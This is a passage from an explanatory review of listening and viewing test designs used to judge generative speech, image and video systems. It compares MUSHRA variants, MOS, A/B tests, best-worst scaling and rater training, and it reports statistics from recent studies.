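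The evidence for that advice is weak. The two anchors appeared in different languages, with different listeners and voices, so the study can't isolate the effect of changing the anchor. An anchor is also useful even if it doesn't change the other scores, because it shows whether listeners in two tests used the scale the same way.

### How many listeners, and how far they agree

Varadhan and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of listeners and sentences to find out how small a test could be, as Wester and colleagues had done for MOS. In Hindi, the average rank correlation with the full test exceeded 0.9 only with at least 20 listeners. More than 30 listeners and 30 sentences always gave a correlation above 0.95. In small tests, extra listeners helped more than extra sentences.

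These figures are a weak standard, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five clips still leaves a correlation of 0.9. Such a swap matters to a company choosing between two similar voices, so it should work out the sample size from the smallest difference that would affect its choice.

Individual scores varied widely. In Hindi, each system's scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, and some listeners were far stricter than others. Listeners also valued different things, which a single rating doesn't show. When the survey described one voice with excellent sound but two mispronounced words, and another with average sound but no mistakes, 56% preferred the first and 33% the second.

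The averages were steadier. In an extended Hindi test with seven clips per screen, the researchers secretly included VITS twice, and the copies scored 69.0 and 68.5. Adding a stronger system, XTTS, did not change the order of the others. Both results suggest that listeners could handle seven clips at once.

### Removing the label and adding a scoresheet

Varadhan and colleagues then tried two changes. One removed the button marked "reference" but left the human recording among the unlabelled clips. The other gave listeners a scoresheet. They rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 and counted specific errors, and a formula produced the score:

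score = average of the three ratings − 25 × skipped words − 10 × severe mispronunciations − 5 × other errors.

The other errors were mild mispronunciations, unnatural pauses or changes of speed, digital noises, and sudden changes in energy. A clip rated 90, 85 and 95 would start at 90, and one mild mispronunciation and one skipped word would lower it to 60. Listeners could revise their entries if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

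The table shows the best system in each language.

| Version of the test | VITS, Hindi | Anchor, Hindi | Human, Hindi | StyleTTS2, Tamil | Human, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7 | 70.8 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| No labelled reference | 68.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Scoresheet | 75.6 | 80.7 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Both changes | 85.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 96.0 |

Removing the label cut the human recording's lead over the systems from 16.5 to 7.6 points in Hindi and from 13.8 to 2.1 in Tamil. Most of the change in Hindi, and just over half in Tamil, came from a fall in the recording's score. The label therefore seems to have raised the recording's score as well as lowered the systems' scores, which would happen if listeners recognised the hidden copy of the reference.

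The scoresheet made the ratings more consistent. Standard deviations fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, while the gaps between the systems stayed about the same, so a test of the same size could separate them more reliably. The scoresheet also showed what was wrong with each voice. In English, VITS had nearly twice as many sudden changes in energy as StyleTTS2, and StyleTTS2 had almost twice as many digital noises as VITS.

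The higher scores are less meaningful. The suggested scores were 70 for a robotic delivery, 60 to 70 for a strongly digital voice, and 60 for speech that was much too fast or slow. A voice with all three faults would start at about 65, in the "good" band, before any deductions. That helps explain why the broken Tamil anchor rose from 20 to 45. The formula alone would have raised its score, although the researchers suggest that range-equalising bias had pushed it too low in the standard test.

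Several problems remained. The muffled Hindi anchor scored higher than every synthesiser in all four versions. With both changes in place, the human recording still scored five points higher than StyleTTS2 in Tamil, although listeners had preferred StyleTTS2 in direct comparison, and the spread of scores in English did not noticeably shrink. Scoresheets took nearly twice as long to complete. A developer looking for faults may find the extra time worthwhile, but one who only needs to know which voice people prefer can ask them directly.

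### One system at a time

With a standard MUSHRA test, a company also has to retest all the old systems whenever a new one appears. Lechler and Balić of Cisco designed MUSHRA-1S to avoid this. Each trial contains one test system, plus a reference and an anchor that stay the same from test to test, so the company can add systems indefinitely without crowding the screen.

The two researchers compared MUSHRA-1S with standard MUSHRA and with absolute category rating (ACR) on 100 speech recordings. Listeners from a crowdsourcing site rated codecs. The anchor was the same speech heavily compressed by Opus, a widely used codec, which resembles codec flaws more closely than a low-pass filter does.

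With three versions of Opus that differed clearly in quality, all three methods gave the same ranking, and the two kinds of MUSHRA score differed by at most 3.4 points. With four codecs closer in quality and a better anchor, the MUSHRA scores differed by at most about half a point. Both MUSHRA tests found a significant difference between two of these codecs, but ACR did not.

The third comparison, of four high-quality codecs, gave mixed results. With the poorer anchor, MUSHRA-1S and ACR both ranked Stablecodec below another codec, ESC, but standard MUSHRA did not. This conflict remained after more ratings were collected and after the MUSHRA-1S test was repeated. With the better anchor, MUSHRA-1S ranked Stablecodec above ESC and closely matched standard MUSHRA, while ACR could not separate neighbouring codecs. Lechler and Balić suspect that particular flaws in the poorer anchor contributed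 but could not explain the whole pattern.

The better anchor also lowered the codecs' scores and widened the gaps between some of them. This is more direct evidence about anchors than the Hindi-Tamil comparison, and it suggests that leaving anchors out can change a result.

Part of the close agreement comes from rescaling. The researchers adjusted the MUSHRA-1S scores so that the anchor and reference matched their values in the standard test, so only the scores of the systems in between could differ. Long-running comparisons would depend on the same rescaling, although ITU warns against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests. MUSHRA-1S also needs 15 ratings per listener and sentence for five systems, compared with seven on one shared screen with the same anchor, because the listener rates the reference and anchor again for each system.

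MUSHRA-1S looks like a good compromise for codecs that many teams will submit over several years. The case for using it on text-to-speech is weaker, because the experiments did not include text-to-speech and every trial still has a reference recording. Listeners may even pay more attention to how a system differs from the recording when it is the only system on the screen.

### Tests that are only "MUSHRA-like"

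Many researchers keep MUSHRA's sliders but drop the reference and anchors. ITU complains in the standard that people often call these tests MUSHRA. Two papers from 2026 show what such tests can still measure. Both concern speech tokenizers, which turn speech into a sequence of units that a language model can learn to produce.

*Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a tokenizer by building text-to-speech systems on it and on its rivals. Listeners had no labelled reference or low-pass anchors, but a human recording was hidden among the clips. In the sound-quality test, the medians of all 14 systems ranged from about 71 to 77, and the human recording scored 74.9. Two systems scored 77.1, but their confidence intervals overlapped with the human recording's. The test therefore doesn't show that either system sounded better than a person, and it hardly separated the systems from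 one another.

Huang and colleagues had too many systems to fit on one screen, so they divided them into groups and adjusted the scores using the human recording in each group. This corrects for a group of listeners who are strict about everything, but it can't fully correct for a group that spreads its scores more widely. That requires a second fixed point lower on the scale, which a shared anchor would have provided.

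*Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, by Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), describes a naturalness test without a reference, anchor or human recording. Listeners saw the text and rated how fluid and human-like each reading was. In one test, the two sizes of the new tokenizer, Facto, scored 65.3 and 65.5, effectively tied with Kanade at 65.1 because the margins of error were above two points. The larger Facto scored 61.2 in a separate test of versions that use twice as many units per second. The two tests had no clip in common, so readers can't tell whether this version sounds worse or its listeners were stricter.

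Van Niekerk and colleagues also tested how closely each system imitated a speaker, this time giving listeners a recording of that speaker as a reference. Scores ranged from 15.5 to 78.9, and Facto beat Kanade by more than ten points. The reference was appropriate here because the systems were supposed to match it. Listeners were told to ignore differences in emotion and speaking style, which they would have marked down if simply asked to rate how well each output matched the reference.

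Cooper and colleagues point out that without anchors, scores from MUSHRA-like tests are as relative as MOS scores. A score of 65 means only that a system did better than the lower-scoring systems on the same screen. These tests can still rank a few systems efficiently because each listener compares them on the same sentence. As with MOS, including human recordings and a familiar older system in every test would make scores easier to compare across tests.

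### Pictures, video and written text

The ITU also uses MUSHRA's scale, with the same five bands from 0 to 100, for television pictures. Whether the rest of the method works outside audio depends on whether a true reference exists and how easily people can compare the versions.

Images are the easiest case because a viewer can see several at once and doesn't have to remember any of them. If a program sharpens a blurred photograph, the original can serve as the reference and a more heavily blurred copy as an anchor. But a picture made from the prompt "a dog on a beach" has no original, and using one particular photograph as the reference would reward pictures with a similar dog.

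Viewers can switch between two compressed copies of a film at the same frame, but two generated videos may show different events at that moment. Viewers then have to watch each video through and remember it, which loses much of the benefit of presenting them on one screen.

Written text takes even longer to compare. A quick reader would need about 15 minutes to read eight 500-word answers for a single trial. Readers also care about several qualities, such as accuracy and style, but the ITU allows only one per trial because several questions at once can confuse or overburden people. The method suits short texts that can be checked against a source, such as translated sentences, better than open-ended answers.

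MUSHRA suits text best when people will hear it. *Ready to Speak*, by Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), trains language models to write answers that a speech system can read aloud without misreading symbols, abbreviations or web addresses. The researchers tested answers from two settings, a coffee-shop assistant and cooking recipes, using a program that checks for troublesome patterns. They also had a speech system read the answers aloud, transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser, and counted the errors. In a MUSHRA study, human listeners' ratings agreed with these automatic measures.

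This use avoids some of the difficulties with generated speech. If the same voice reads every version, differences in the scores come from the writing. The paper's datasets also pair each answer that is easy to speak with one that is hard to speak, which could serve as the reference and the anchor respectively. But an answer can be easy to listen to and still be wrong, so Thonet and colleagues measured helpfulness separately, using another language model as the judge.

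## The same speech judged under different designs

*MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) concluded that A/B preference tests compare speech systems more reliably than MOS tests. *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues, 2024) found MOS, A/B and best-worst scaling (BWS) "broadly equally valid".

Camp and colleagues checked whether a test gives the same result when repeated, while Wells and colleagues checked whether different designs give the same pattern of results. Other researchers look at sensitivity, the ability to detect a small difference. A design can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. If every listener gave every voice a 4, a MOS test would give the same result each time but detect no differences between voices. Two designs can also rank ten voices in nearly the same order even though only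 one can separate the best two.

### Google repeats 113 tests

Camp and colleagues at Google searched the company's listening tests from the previous year for cases where it had compared two text-to-speech systems directly and had also run a separate MOS test on each, using the same sentences. They chose 40 cases, which came to 113 tests rather than 120 because some cases shared a MOS test. Both designs had shown a significant difference in a quarter of the cases, neither had in another quarter, and only one had in the rest. The team reran every test in October and November 2022.

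Each test had about 1,000 clips or pairs, with one rating for each. MOS listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A/B listeners rated which clip sounded better on the scale from -3 to +3, so the A/B score here is a CMOS. The table shows how closely the repeated results followed the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Result | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
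|---|---|---|
| A/B score | 0.975 | 0.809 |
| MOS of one system | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| Difference between two MOS, same pairs as the A/B tests | 0.835 | 0.596 |
| Difference between two MOS, random pairs | 0.945 | 0.893 |

The first and third rows are the relevant comparison for a company choosing between two voices. Subtracting one MOS from another combines the errors of both tests. Google also mostly compares similar systems, so the real differences were small and easily lost in noise. When the researchers paired each system with a random partner instead, the differences were larger and the correlation rose to 0.945. Separate MOS tests can therefore distinguish a good voice from a bad one, but they are much less dependable for two similar voices. The advantage of A/B tests is less certain for ranks, where the confidence intervals overlap.

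The comparison puts MOS at a disadvantage because each MOS test contained only one system. Differences in how strictly listeners rate therefore didn't cancel out, as they largely would have if the same people had rated both voices. Camp and colleagues leave MOS tests with several systems to future work, so their result favours a direct comparison over two separate MOS tests, but not necessarily over one well-designed MOS test of both voices.

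The average MOS hardly changed between the two runs (the estimated change was 0.015 ± 0.021 points). This is consistent with the steep fall in Tacotron 2's published scores because Google kept the question, scale and sentences the same and included no other system that could influence the ratings. A company can compare MOS values over a year if it controls its tests that tightly, though individual scores still moved by 0.068 points on average.

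### Resampling listeners instead of ratings

That movement was 2.83 times what the usual standard errors predicted, compared with 1.67 times for A/B tests. The main reason is that ratings from the same listener resemble each other, and the usual formula doesn't account for this clustering.

The cluster bootstrap corrects for this by resampling whole listeners. Suppose four listeners rate ten clips each. The first gives every clip a 5, the second and third always give a 4, and the fourth always gives a 3, so the MOS is 4.0.

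1. Software draws four listeners at random, and the same person can come up more than once. It might draw the first listener twice, then the third and the fourth.
2. It takes all ten ratings from each listener it drew, counting the first listener's ratings twice, and averages them. The result is 4.25.
3. It repeats the draw many times. Camp and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
4. The standard deviation of all those averages is the standard error, which here is about 0.35.

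An ordinary bootstrap would resample the 40 ratings individually, as if each came from a different person. This would give a standard error of only 0.11 and a margin of error of 0.22 points instead of 0.69. The gap between the two margins is usually smaller in practice because real listeners vary their ratings from clip to clip. A real test also needs far more than four listeners with either method.

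If listeners gave different numbers of ratings, the software keeps drawing listeners until it has as many ratings as the original test, and uses only part of the last listener's ratings. A quicker alternative is to calculate how similar each person's ratings are and reduce the sample size accordingly, as in the earlier example where 200 votes counted as 69.

Camp and colleagues could check these methods against the repeated tests. Two runs of the same test should differ by about 1.13 standard errors on average.

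| Average change between runs | MOS | A/B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Predicted by the usual formula | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Predicted by the cluster bootstrap | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Predicted with a reduced sample size | 0.068 | 0.046 |

For a typical MOS test in the study, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.04 points, but the repeated tests imply about 0.12. If the new voice led by 0.1 points across two separate tests of this kind, the lead would be significant under the usual formula but not under the cluster bootstrap.

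To check whether the larger errors came only from drawing ratings in blocks, the researchers shuffled the ratings among listeners and kept the blocks the same size. The errors shrank to nearly the ordinary level, so each listener's ratings really were similar to one another.

Clustering affected A/B tests less, probably because a strict listener is strict with both clips. MOS results also varied more between repeated tests when there were fewer listeners, but A/B tests showed no significant effect of listener numbers on this variation. This is another reason to use A/B tests when only a few listeners are available.

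Resampling listeners isn't enough when many people rate the same clips, because a difficult sentence lowers all their ratings. For such tests, Camp and colleagues suggest mixed-effects models, which estimate the effects of each listener and each sentence at the same time.

### Two crowds and a panel of experts

MUSHRA can also give repeatable results, even with untrained listeners. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, tested four speech codecs on 40 recordings. They ran the test with listeners from two crowdsourcing sites, Prolific and MTurk, and repeated it on both several months later. Expert listeners at Cisco, where the researchers work, took the same test.

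| Tests compared | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Prolific, first and second run | 0.98 |
| MTurk, first and second run | 0.99 |
| Prolific and experts | 0.95 |
| MTurk and experts | 0.89–0.90 |

All the groups ranked the codecs in the same order. MTurk listeners' scores were at least as repeatable as Prolific listeners' scores but matched the experts' less closely, partly because they bunched near the top of the scale. A test can therefore give repeatable results that are biased in the same way each time.

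The design partly explains the high correlations. The codecs covered a range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as with Google's random pairs. The software also screened out listeners who failed to rank the reference first and the anchor last, and those who remained were more likely to agree. Lechler and colleagues also made the task easier by using clips of about six seconds. They advise showing untrained listeners no more than six versions on a screen, half of ITU's limit.

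### Picking the best and the worst

The third design that Wells and colleagues tested was best-worst scaling (BWS). A listener hears a small set of clips, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. These two choices give the listener's order for five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

The simplest score is the number of times a voice was best minus the number of times it was worst, divided by the number of screens it appeared on. A voice that was best on 40 of 100 screens and worst on 10 scores 0.3. Like a win rate, this score depends on the voice's rivals, so researchers often use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two clips. It assumes that

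P(A first, then B, C, D) = a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d).

At each step, a clip's chance of being ranked next is its strength divided by the total strength of the clips not yet ranked. A BWS listener doesn't rank B and C against each other, so the analyst can add the probabilities of the two orders that fit the answer.

Wells and colleagues ran new MOS, A/B and BWS tests on some of the speech from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They compared the results, measured how fast listeners worked, and asked them which test they liked. MOS was perhaps not the fastest or the easiest, although giving a single rating looks simplest. BWS had theoretical advantages, but listeners seemed to like it less, which matters in a long test because people who dislike a task may stop paying attention. The speech was also more than ten years old, and designs that agree about it may still differ in how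 well they separate today's best voices.

BWS is useful when there are too many systems for a MUSHRA screen. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (Sanchez, Minixhofer et al., 2026) used it to compare 17 systems that recreate the voices of people with speech disorders. Each screen had four clips, chosen from the systems' outputs and the person's own recording. One group of 46 listeners judged which clips were easiest to understand. Each of them completed 25 screens, which took 19 minutes on average. Another group of 47 judged which clips came closest to how the person might have sounded before the disorder.

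The two questions gave very different rankings. StyleTTS2 came first for intelligibility and eleventh for recreating the voice. Its scores imply that it would beat the original recording about 92% of the time for intelligibility and 31% of the time for recreating the voice. A researcher comparing two designs therefore has to keep the question the same, or a change of wording may look like an effect of the design. Sanchez and colleagues chose BWS partly because it needs fewer screens than MOS, but they did not run a MOS test for comparison.

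### Removing the worst clip first

Unlike BWS, ranking by elimination produces a complete order. The listener removes the worst clip, then the worst of those that remain, until only the best is left. With five clips, four decisions are enough to determine which clip is preferred in each of the ten pairs.

In *Subjective Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Models* (2023), Kayyar, Dittmar and colleagues compared this method with absolute category rating. To control how much the voices differed, they used copies of one text-to-speech model saved at different points in its training, from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. According to the team's poster, one test used four copies that sounded clearly different, and the other added a fifth that sounded close to the best.

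The two methods gave statistically similar results, even with the fifth copy. This is surprising because direct comparisons have often been more sensitive than separate ratings. Side-by-side listening revealed a gap between VITS and human speech that MOS ratings had not shown, and Lechler and Balić separated two codecs with MUSHRA but not with ACR. But Kayyar and colleagues tested only one model and one voice, and finding no difference between the methods doesn't prove that they are equally sensitive. Their result suggests that the choice between these two designs may matter little when comparing a few versions of the same voice.

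### Sixty good voices in two orders

A larger comparison shows how much two sets of results can disagree even when they are highly correlated. *Continual Subjective Evaluation Method of Speech by Merging Sort-based Preference Tests* (Yasuda, Yamagishi and Toda, 2025) used preference tests to re-rank the 60 voices with the highest MOS from a collection of 175, including nine sets of human recordings.

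Sixty voices form 1,770 pairs, so the researchers used a sorting program to select which pairs to test. It started from the MOS order and collected choices for one pair until a winner was clear or the pair reached its initial limit of 240 choices. It then moved the voices in the ranking and selected another pair. The full ranking took 216 pairs and 65,460 choices by Japanese listeners.

The new ranking had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.943 with the old one. Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs that kept their order with the number that reversed it, was 0.798, so about one pair of voices in ten, or nearly 180 of the 1,770, had reversed order. Most of the movement was between ranks 10 and 30 and between ranks 40 and 60, where many voices had similar MOS values.

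Yasuda and colleagues see this as a sign that preference tests can separate voices whose ratings MOS compresses into a narrow range. Some of the changes in rank may come from noise in the original ratings, since Cooper and Yamagishi had found that the order of the top voices changed on retesting. The new order is also uncertain, because only 98 of the 216 pairs had a statistically significant winner, and some pairs needed more than 500 choices. On the other hand, starting from the MOS order probably made the two rankings more alike.

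If a company wants to drop the worst 20 of 60 voices, either ranking will identify most of them. If it wants to know whether the 15th voice is better than the 20th, it should compare those two directly with many listeners.

### When two designs measure different things

The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge is a contest for software that changes a singer's voice. In 2025 it also asked teams to change the singing style, for example to make a plain performance breathy. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared rating tests with preference tests that used a similar sorting program. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.930 for naturalness but only 0.746 for style.

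Listeners had different tasks in the two style tests. In the rating test, they heard a converted clip, a recording in the original style and one in the target style, and said which recording the clip resembled more and how sure they were. In the preference test, they heard clips from two systems and chose the clip closer to the target.

Suppose one system's clip is 2 units from the target style and 3 from the original, while another's is 4 from the target and 10 from the original. The first should win the preference test because it is closer to the target. But in an ABX test, listeners may match the second to the target with more confidence, because it is much farther from the original.

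The preference test had a different weakness. Its style scores correlated at 0.537 with the naturalness preferences, compared with 0.192 for the rating test, and also followed the singer identity scores more closely. Listeners may have chosen the clip that sounded better or more like the right singer, even though the question was about style. Violeta and colleagues therefore don't say that either test is better. It was also hard to choose between tests for StyleTTS2, which MUSHRA listeners marked down although others liked it at least as much as human speech in direct comparisons.

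Discrimination tests and preference tests differ even more. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, 92 listeners judged four noise-removal systems and clean recordings in both kinds of test. The discrimination test was a triangle test, in which two of three clips are identical and the listener picks the odd one out. Listeners were right 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one on about 55% of trials.

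In the preference test, listeners chose one of the two clips 68% of the time. Some of those choices may have been guesses, but the triangle test is also harder because listeners have to remember three clips. Listeners could tell every pair of systems apart more often than chance, but they had no clear favorite among three of the systems. One system, MambAttention, was on average as popular as the clean recordings, although listeners could tell the two apart.

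The study used different sentences for each pair of systems, so its results don't show precisely which pair was easiest to tell apart. Listeners nearly always found the odd clip for some sentences and did no better than chance for others.

None of these designs shows where in a long recording something goes wrong. In *Revisiting Three Text-to-Speech Synthesis Experiments with a Web-Based Audience Response System*, Tånnander, Edlund and Gustafson (2024) reused speech from three earlier studies, one of which had used ratings and another an A/B test, and asked people to click whenever they heard something they disliked. Clicking worked well for texts of about three minutes, where clusters of clicks pointed to particular faults, but less well for slowed-down speech and unrelated single sentences. When a voice is too slow throughout, a listener can give the whole clip a low rating but has no particular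 moment to click.

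## Images and video judged under different designs

An image generator has far more room to get the content wrong than a speech system that reads a given sentence aloud. Suppose a recipe website asks for "three lemons on a blue plate" and receives a beautiful, lifelike picture of two lemons. The picture does well on visual quality and realism but badly on prompt fidelity, which is how closely it follows the request. If the website had asked for a cartoon, realism would not matter. Raters who are asked only "Which picture is better?" have to decide how much each criterion counts, and they may decide differently.

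People can see two images at once but usually watch two videos in turn, and video adds criteria that still images don't have, such as flicker and natural movement. A single image, however good, doesn't show whether the generator would produce the same image every time.

### Four questions about the same pictures

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 judgements of how well pictures followed about 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from existing collections. The researchers produced the other half, mostly with a language model, to test particular skills such as counting or drawing text. Raters judged the pictures in four ways:

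- They rated how well the whole picture matched the prompt.
- They went through the prompt word by word. For the picture of two lemons, they would mark "three" as wrong and "blue" as right.
- They answered yes-or-no questions that a program had derived from the prompt, such as "Are there three lemons?"
- They saw pictures from two models side by side and chose the better match, or said they were unsure.

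The first three methods are absolute, because raters judge one picture at a time. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 to 1. All four models are now obsolete, but their order changes between methods, which shows how much the method matters.

| Model | Existing prompts: overall | Word by word | Yes/no | Skill prompts: overall | Word by word | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
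| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On the existing prompts, Imagen came last in the overall and word-by-word ratings but second on the yes-or-no questions, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second in both ratings and last on the questions. On the skill prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last under all three methods. A company that used only one method on one set of prompts could therefore have dropped the wrong model.

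Averages alone can also mislead. Muse came third in all three columns for the existing prompts, but it was significantly worse than a rival in only two of the 12 comparisons on those prompts (three rivals under four methods). Wiles and colleagues judged it the best model overall, mainly because it rarely lost.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. One prompt asked for a scene without cars, and raters gave three of the four pictures full marks both overall and word by word. The same pictures got only half marks on the yes-or-no questions, because the program had generated a question about whether there were cars, and a truthful "no" lowered a correct picture's score.

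### Why side-by-side raters agreed less

Wiles and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the absolute methods, alpha was above 0.5 in every case but one. They also compared six pairs of models side by side on two sets of prompts, and alpha fell below 0.5 in six of those 12 cases. They concluded that side-by-side comparison seems less reliable than the absolute methods with the same number of raters.

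Lower agreement between raters may not make side-by-side comparison the worse method. Suppose two pictures both show three lemons on a blue plate. Raters who judge them separately will agree that both deserve full marks. Side by side, some raters will call it a tie and others will pick the plate with the better shade of blue. The lower agreement then reflects how similar the pictures are, which a company would want to know.

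Some prompts are also hard to judge by any method. One asked for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that many raters would not recognise, and another for "a futuristic sculpture", which could look like almost anything. The researchers selected 1,256 prompts on which raters agreed fairly well under all three absolute methods. On these, average side-by-side agreement rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 for the existing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 for the skill prompts. Leaving out difficult prompts makes results more consistent, but real users will still write prompts like these.

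On the selected prompts, the methods mostly agreed about which model was better. They agreed less about individual pictures, where the absolute ratings predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. Either kind of test might be good enough to choose a generator, but a developer who needs to know which picture is better for each prompt, for instance to train a model on people's preferences, can't simply replace one with the other.

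The choice of method also affected which automatic scoring program looked best. DSG, a program that answers questions about a picture, followed the absolute ratings more closely than PyramidCLIP, which gives one score for the match between picture and text. But on the existing prompts, PyramidCLIP predicted 64% of the side-by-side choices and DSG only 50%, probably because DSG's yes-or-no answers often give two pictures the same score, so it can't rank them.

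### Training people to compare videos

Most studies that use human raters to judge generated video ask them to compare videos. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 89 papers and found that 44 relied on automatic measures alone. Of the rest, nearly 70% had raters compare videos, while 17 used three-point or five-point ratings. Only eight described training for raters recruited by the laboratory itself, and only two checked whether raters agreed.

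Zhang and colleagues also prefer comparison, arguing that absolute scores are noisy and harder for raters to give. They cite earlier research for this and did not collect absolute scores themselves. Their experiment tested whether training improves comparisons. Three groups of raters judged 2,000 pairs of videos from five models, and each group gave five judgements per pair. One group was 76 people from a crowdsourcing site. The other two were laboratory recruits, one group trained and the other untrained. The training explained each criterion through two or three aspects, each with a worked example. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the laboratory recruits.

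| Criterion | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Consistency over time | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Natural motion | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Agreement with the prompt | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Ethical standards | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Overall preference | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Agreement rose on every criterion but stayed low. The trained recruits ranked the models in the same order as the crowd workers, who had received the same kind of training, but the untrained recruits did not. The match therefore shows that training leads people to apply the same definitions, but it doesn't show that those definitions cover what ordinary viewers notice.

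Training raters can change what a test of overall preference measures. The instructions told raters to consider a video's originality, its emotional and intellectual value, and the other five criteria. A company that wants to know which video its customers like should probably let raters decide what to value, even if the raters agree less with each other.

The study also reduced the number of pairs raters had to judge to compare several models. Raters first judged 200 pairs that were hard to separate using automatic measures. Software then estimated each model's strength with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, and skipped many of the pairs whose models were far apart in strength. It stopped once the ranking had stayed the same for several batches. Raters judged 1,068 pairs on average instead of 2,000, and the ranking was consistent with the full test.

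Lee found little benefit in choosing the prompts that best separate two chatbots, but this design saves votes by skipping pairs whose order is already clear. Once Gen2, the strongest video model, is clearly ahead of Latte, more votes on that pair hardly affect the ranking, though they would still help to show how large the lead is. About three quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, and its score was the least certain of the five.

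### Whether comparing is faster

In a comparison, the rater makes only a simple choice but has to look at two things. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, timed eight people on three tasks of ten questions each. The tasks used captions for existing images, so the results apply only indirectly to generated pictures.

To compare agreement across tasks, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices. Someone who gave one caption a 4 and another a 2 counted as preferring the first. Cohen's kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

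| Task | Seconds per question | Agreement (kappa) | Average gap in quality, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a caption fits its image, from 1 to 5 | 10.16 | 0.69 | – |
| Choose which of two images has the better-fitting caption | 9.45 | 0.85 | 2.57 |
| Choose the better of two captions for one image | 9.52 | 0.78 | 1.16 |

Minni and colleagues count their timing results as support for the hypothesis that comparing is faster than rating, though they acknowledge that comparison had no significant speed advantage. Five of the eight people were faster at comparing captions for different images than at rating, and three were slower. For two captions of the same image, the split was four to four. The researchers note that reading takes up much of the time and that a comparison requires about twice as much reading. They also cite an earlier experiment with paintings, where a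 rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. Comparison may therefore save more time when people can take in the stimulus at a glance but find it hard to score.

Time per question is also a poor guide to how long a full ranking takes. Rating ten captions takes about 100 seconds and gives at least a rough order for all of them. Comparing all 45 pairs of those captions would take about seven minutes at 9.45 seconds per pair, though a good choice of pairs would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

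The higher agreement for comparisons is also less impressive because many of the pairs differed widely in quality, whereas the converted ratings included many captions of similar quality. The average gap was 2.57 points for pairs with different images and 1.16 for pairs with the same image, and agreement was lower in the task with the smaller gap. A fair test would use the same captions, with the same gaps, for both tasks.

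### Ratings that fit the fault

Raters may also disagree because a single number poorly describes what they see. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., 2026) tested this with six professional raters with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. The same six people judged each kind of fault in images that three recent models had generated from 30 prompts.

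| What raters judged | How they answered | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Visual flaws | Painting over the flawed areas | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Text in the picture | Right or wrong | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Text in the picture | Graded rating | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Text in the picture | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
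| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes or no | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes or no, with example pictures | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Graded similarity to example pictures | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

The word-by-word method for text also catches words that don't belong. The score is

max(0, correct words − gaps with unwanted text) / number of words requested.

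If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the picture shows "OPEN 24 HUORS", two of three words are right and the score is 0.67. If the picture also repeats "OPEN" at the end, the score falls to 0.33. On a right-or-wrong question, both signs would get the same mark as a sign covered in gibberish.

Example pictures helped most when raters didn't know what the subject should look like. Raters answered "unsure" to 63% of the questions about landmarks, styles and named things when they had no examples, but to only 2.5% when they could see three pictures of the real landmark or style. The examples help because the generated picture is supposed to resemble them, just as a recording of the speaker helps in a test of voice imitation.

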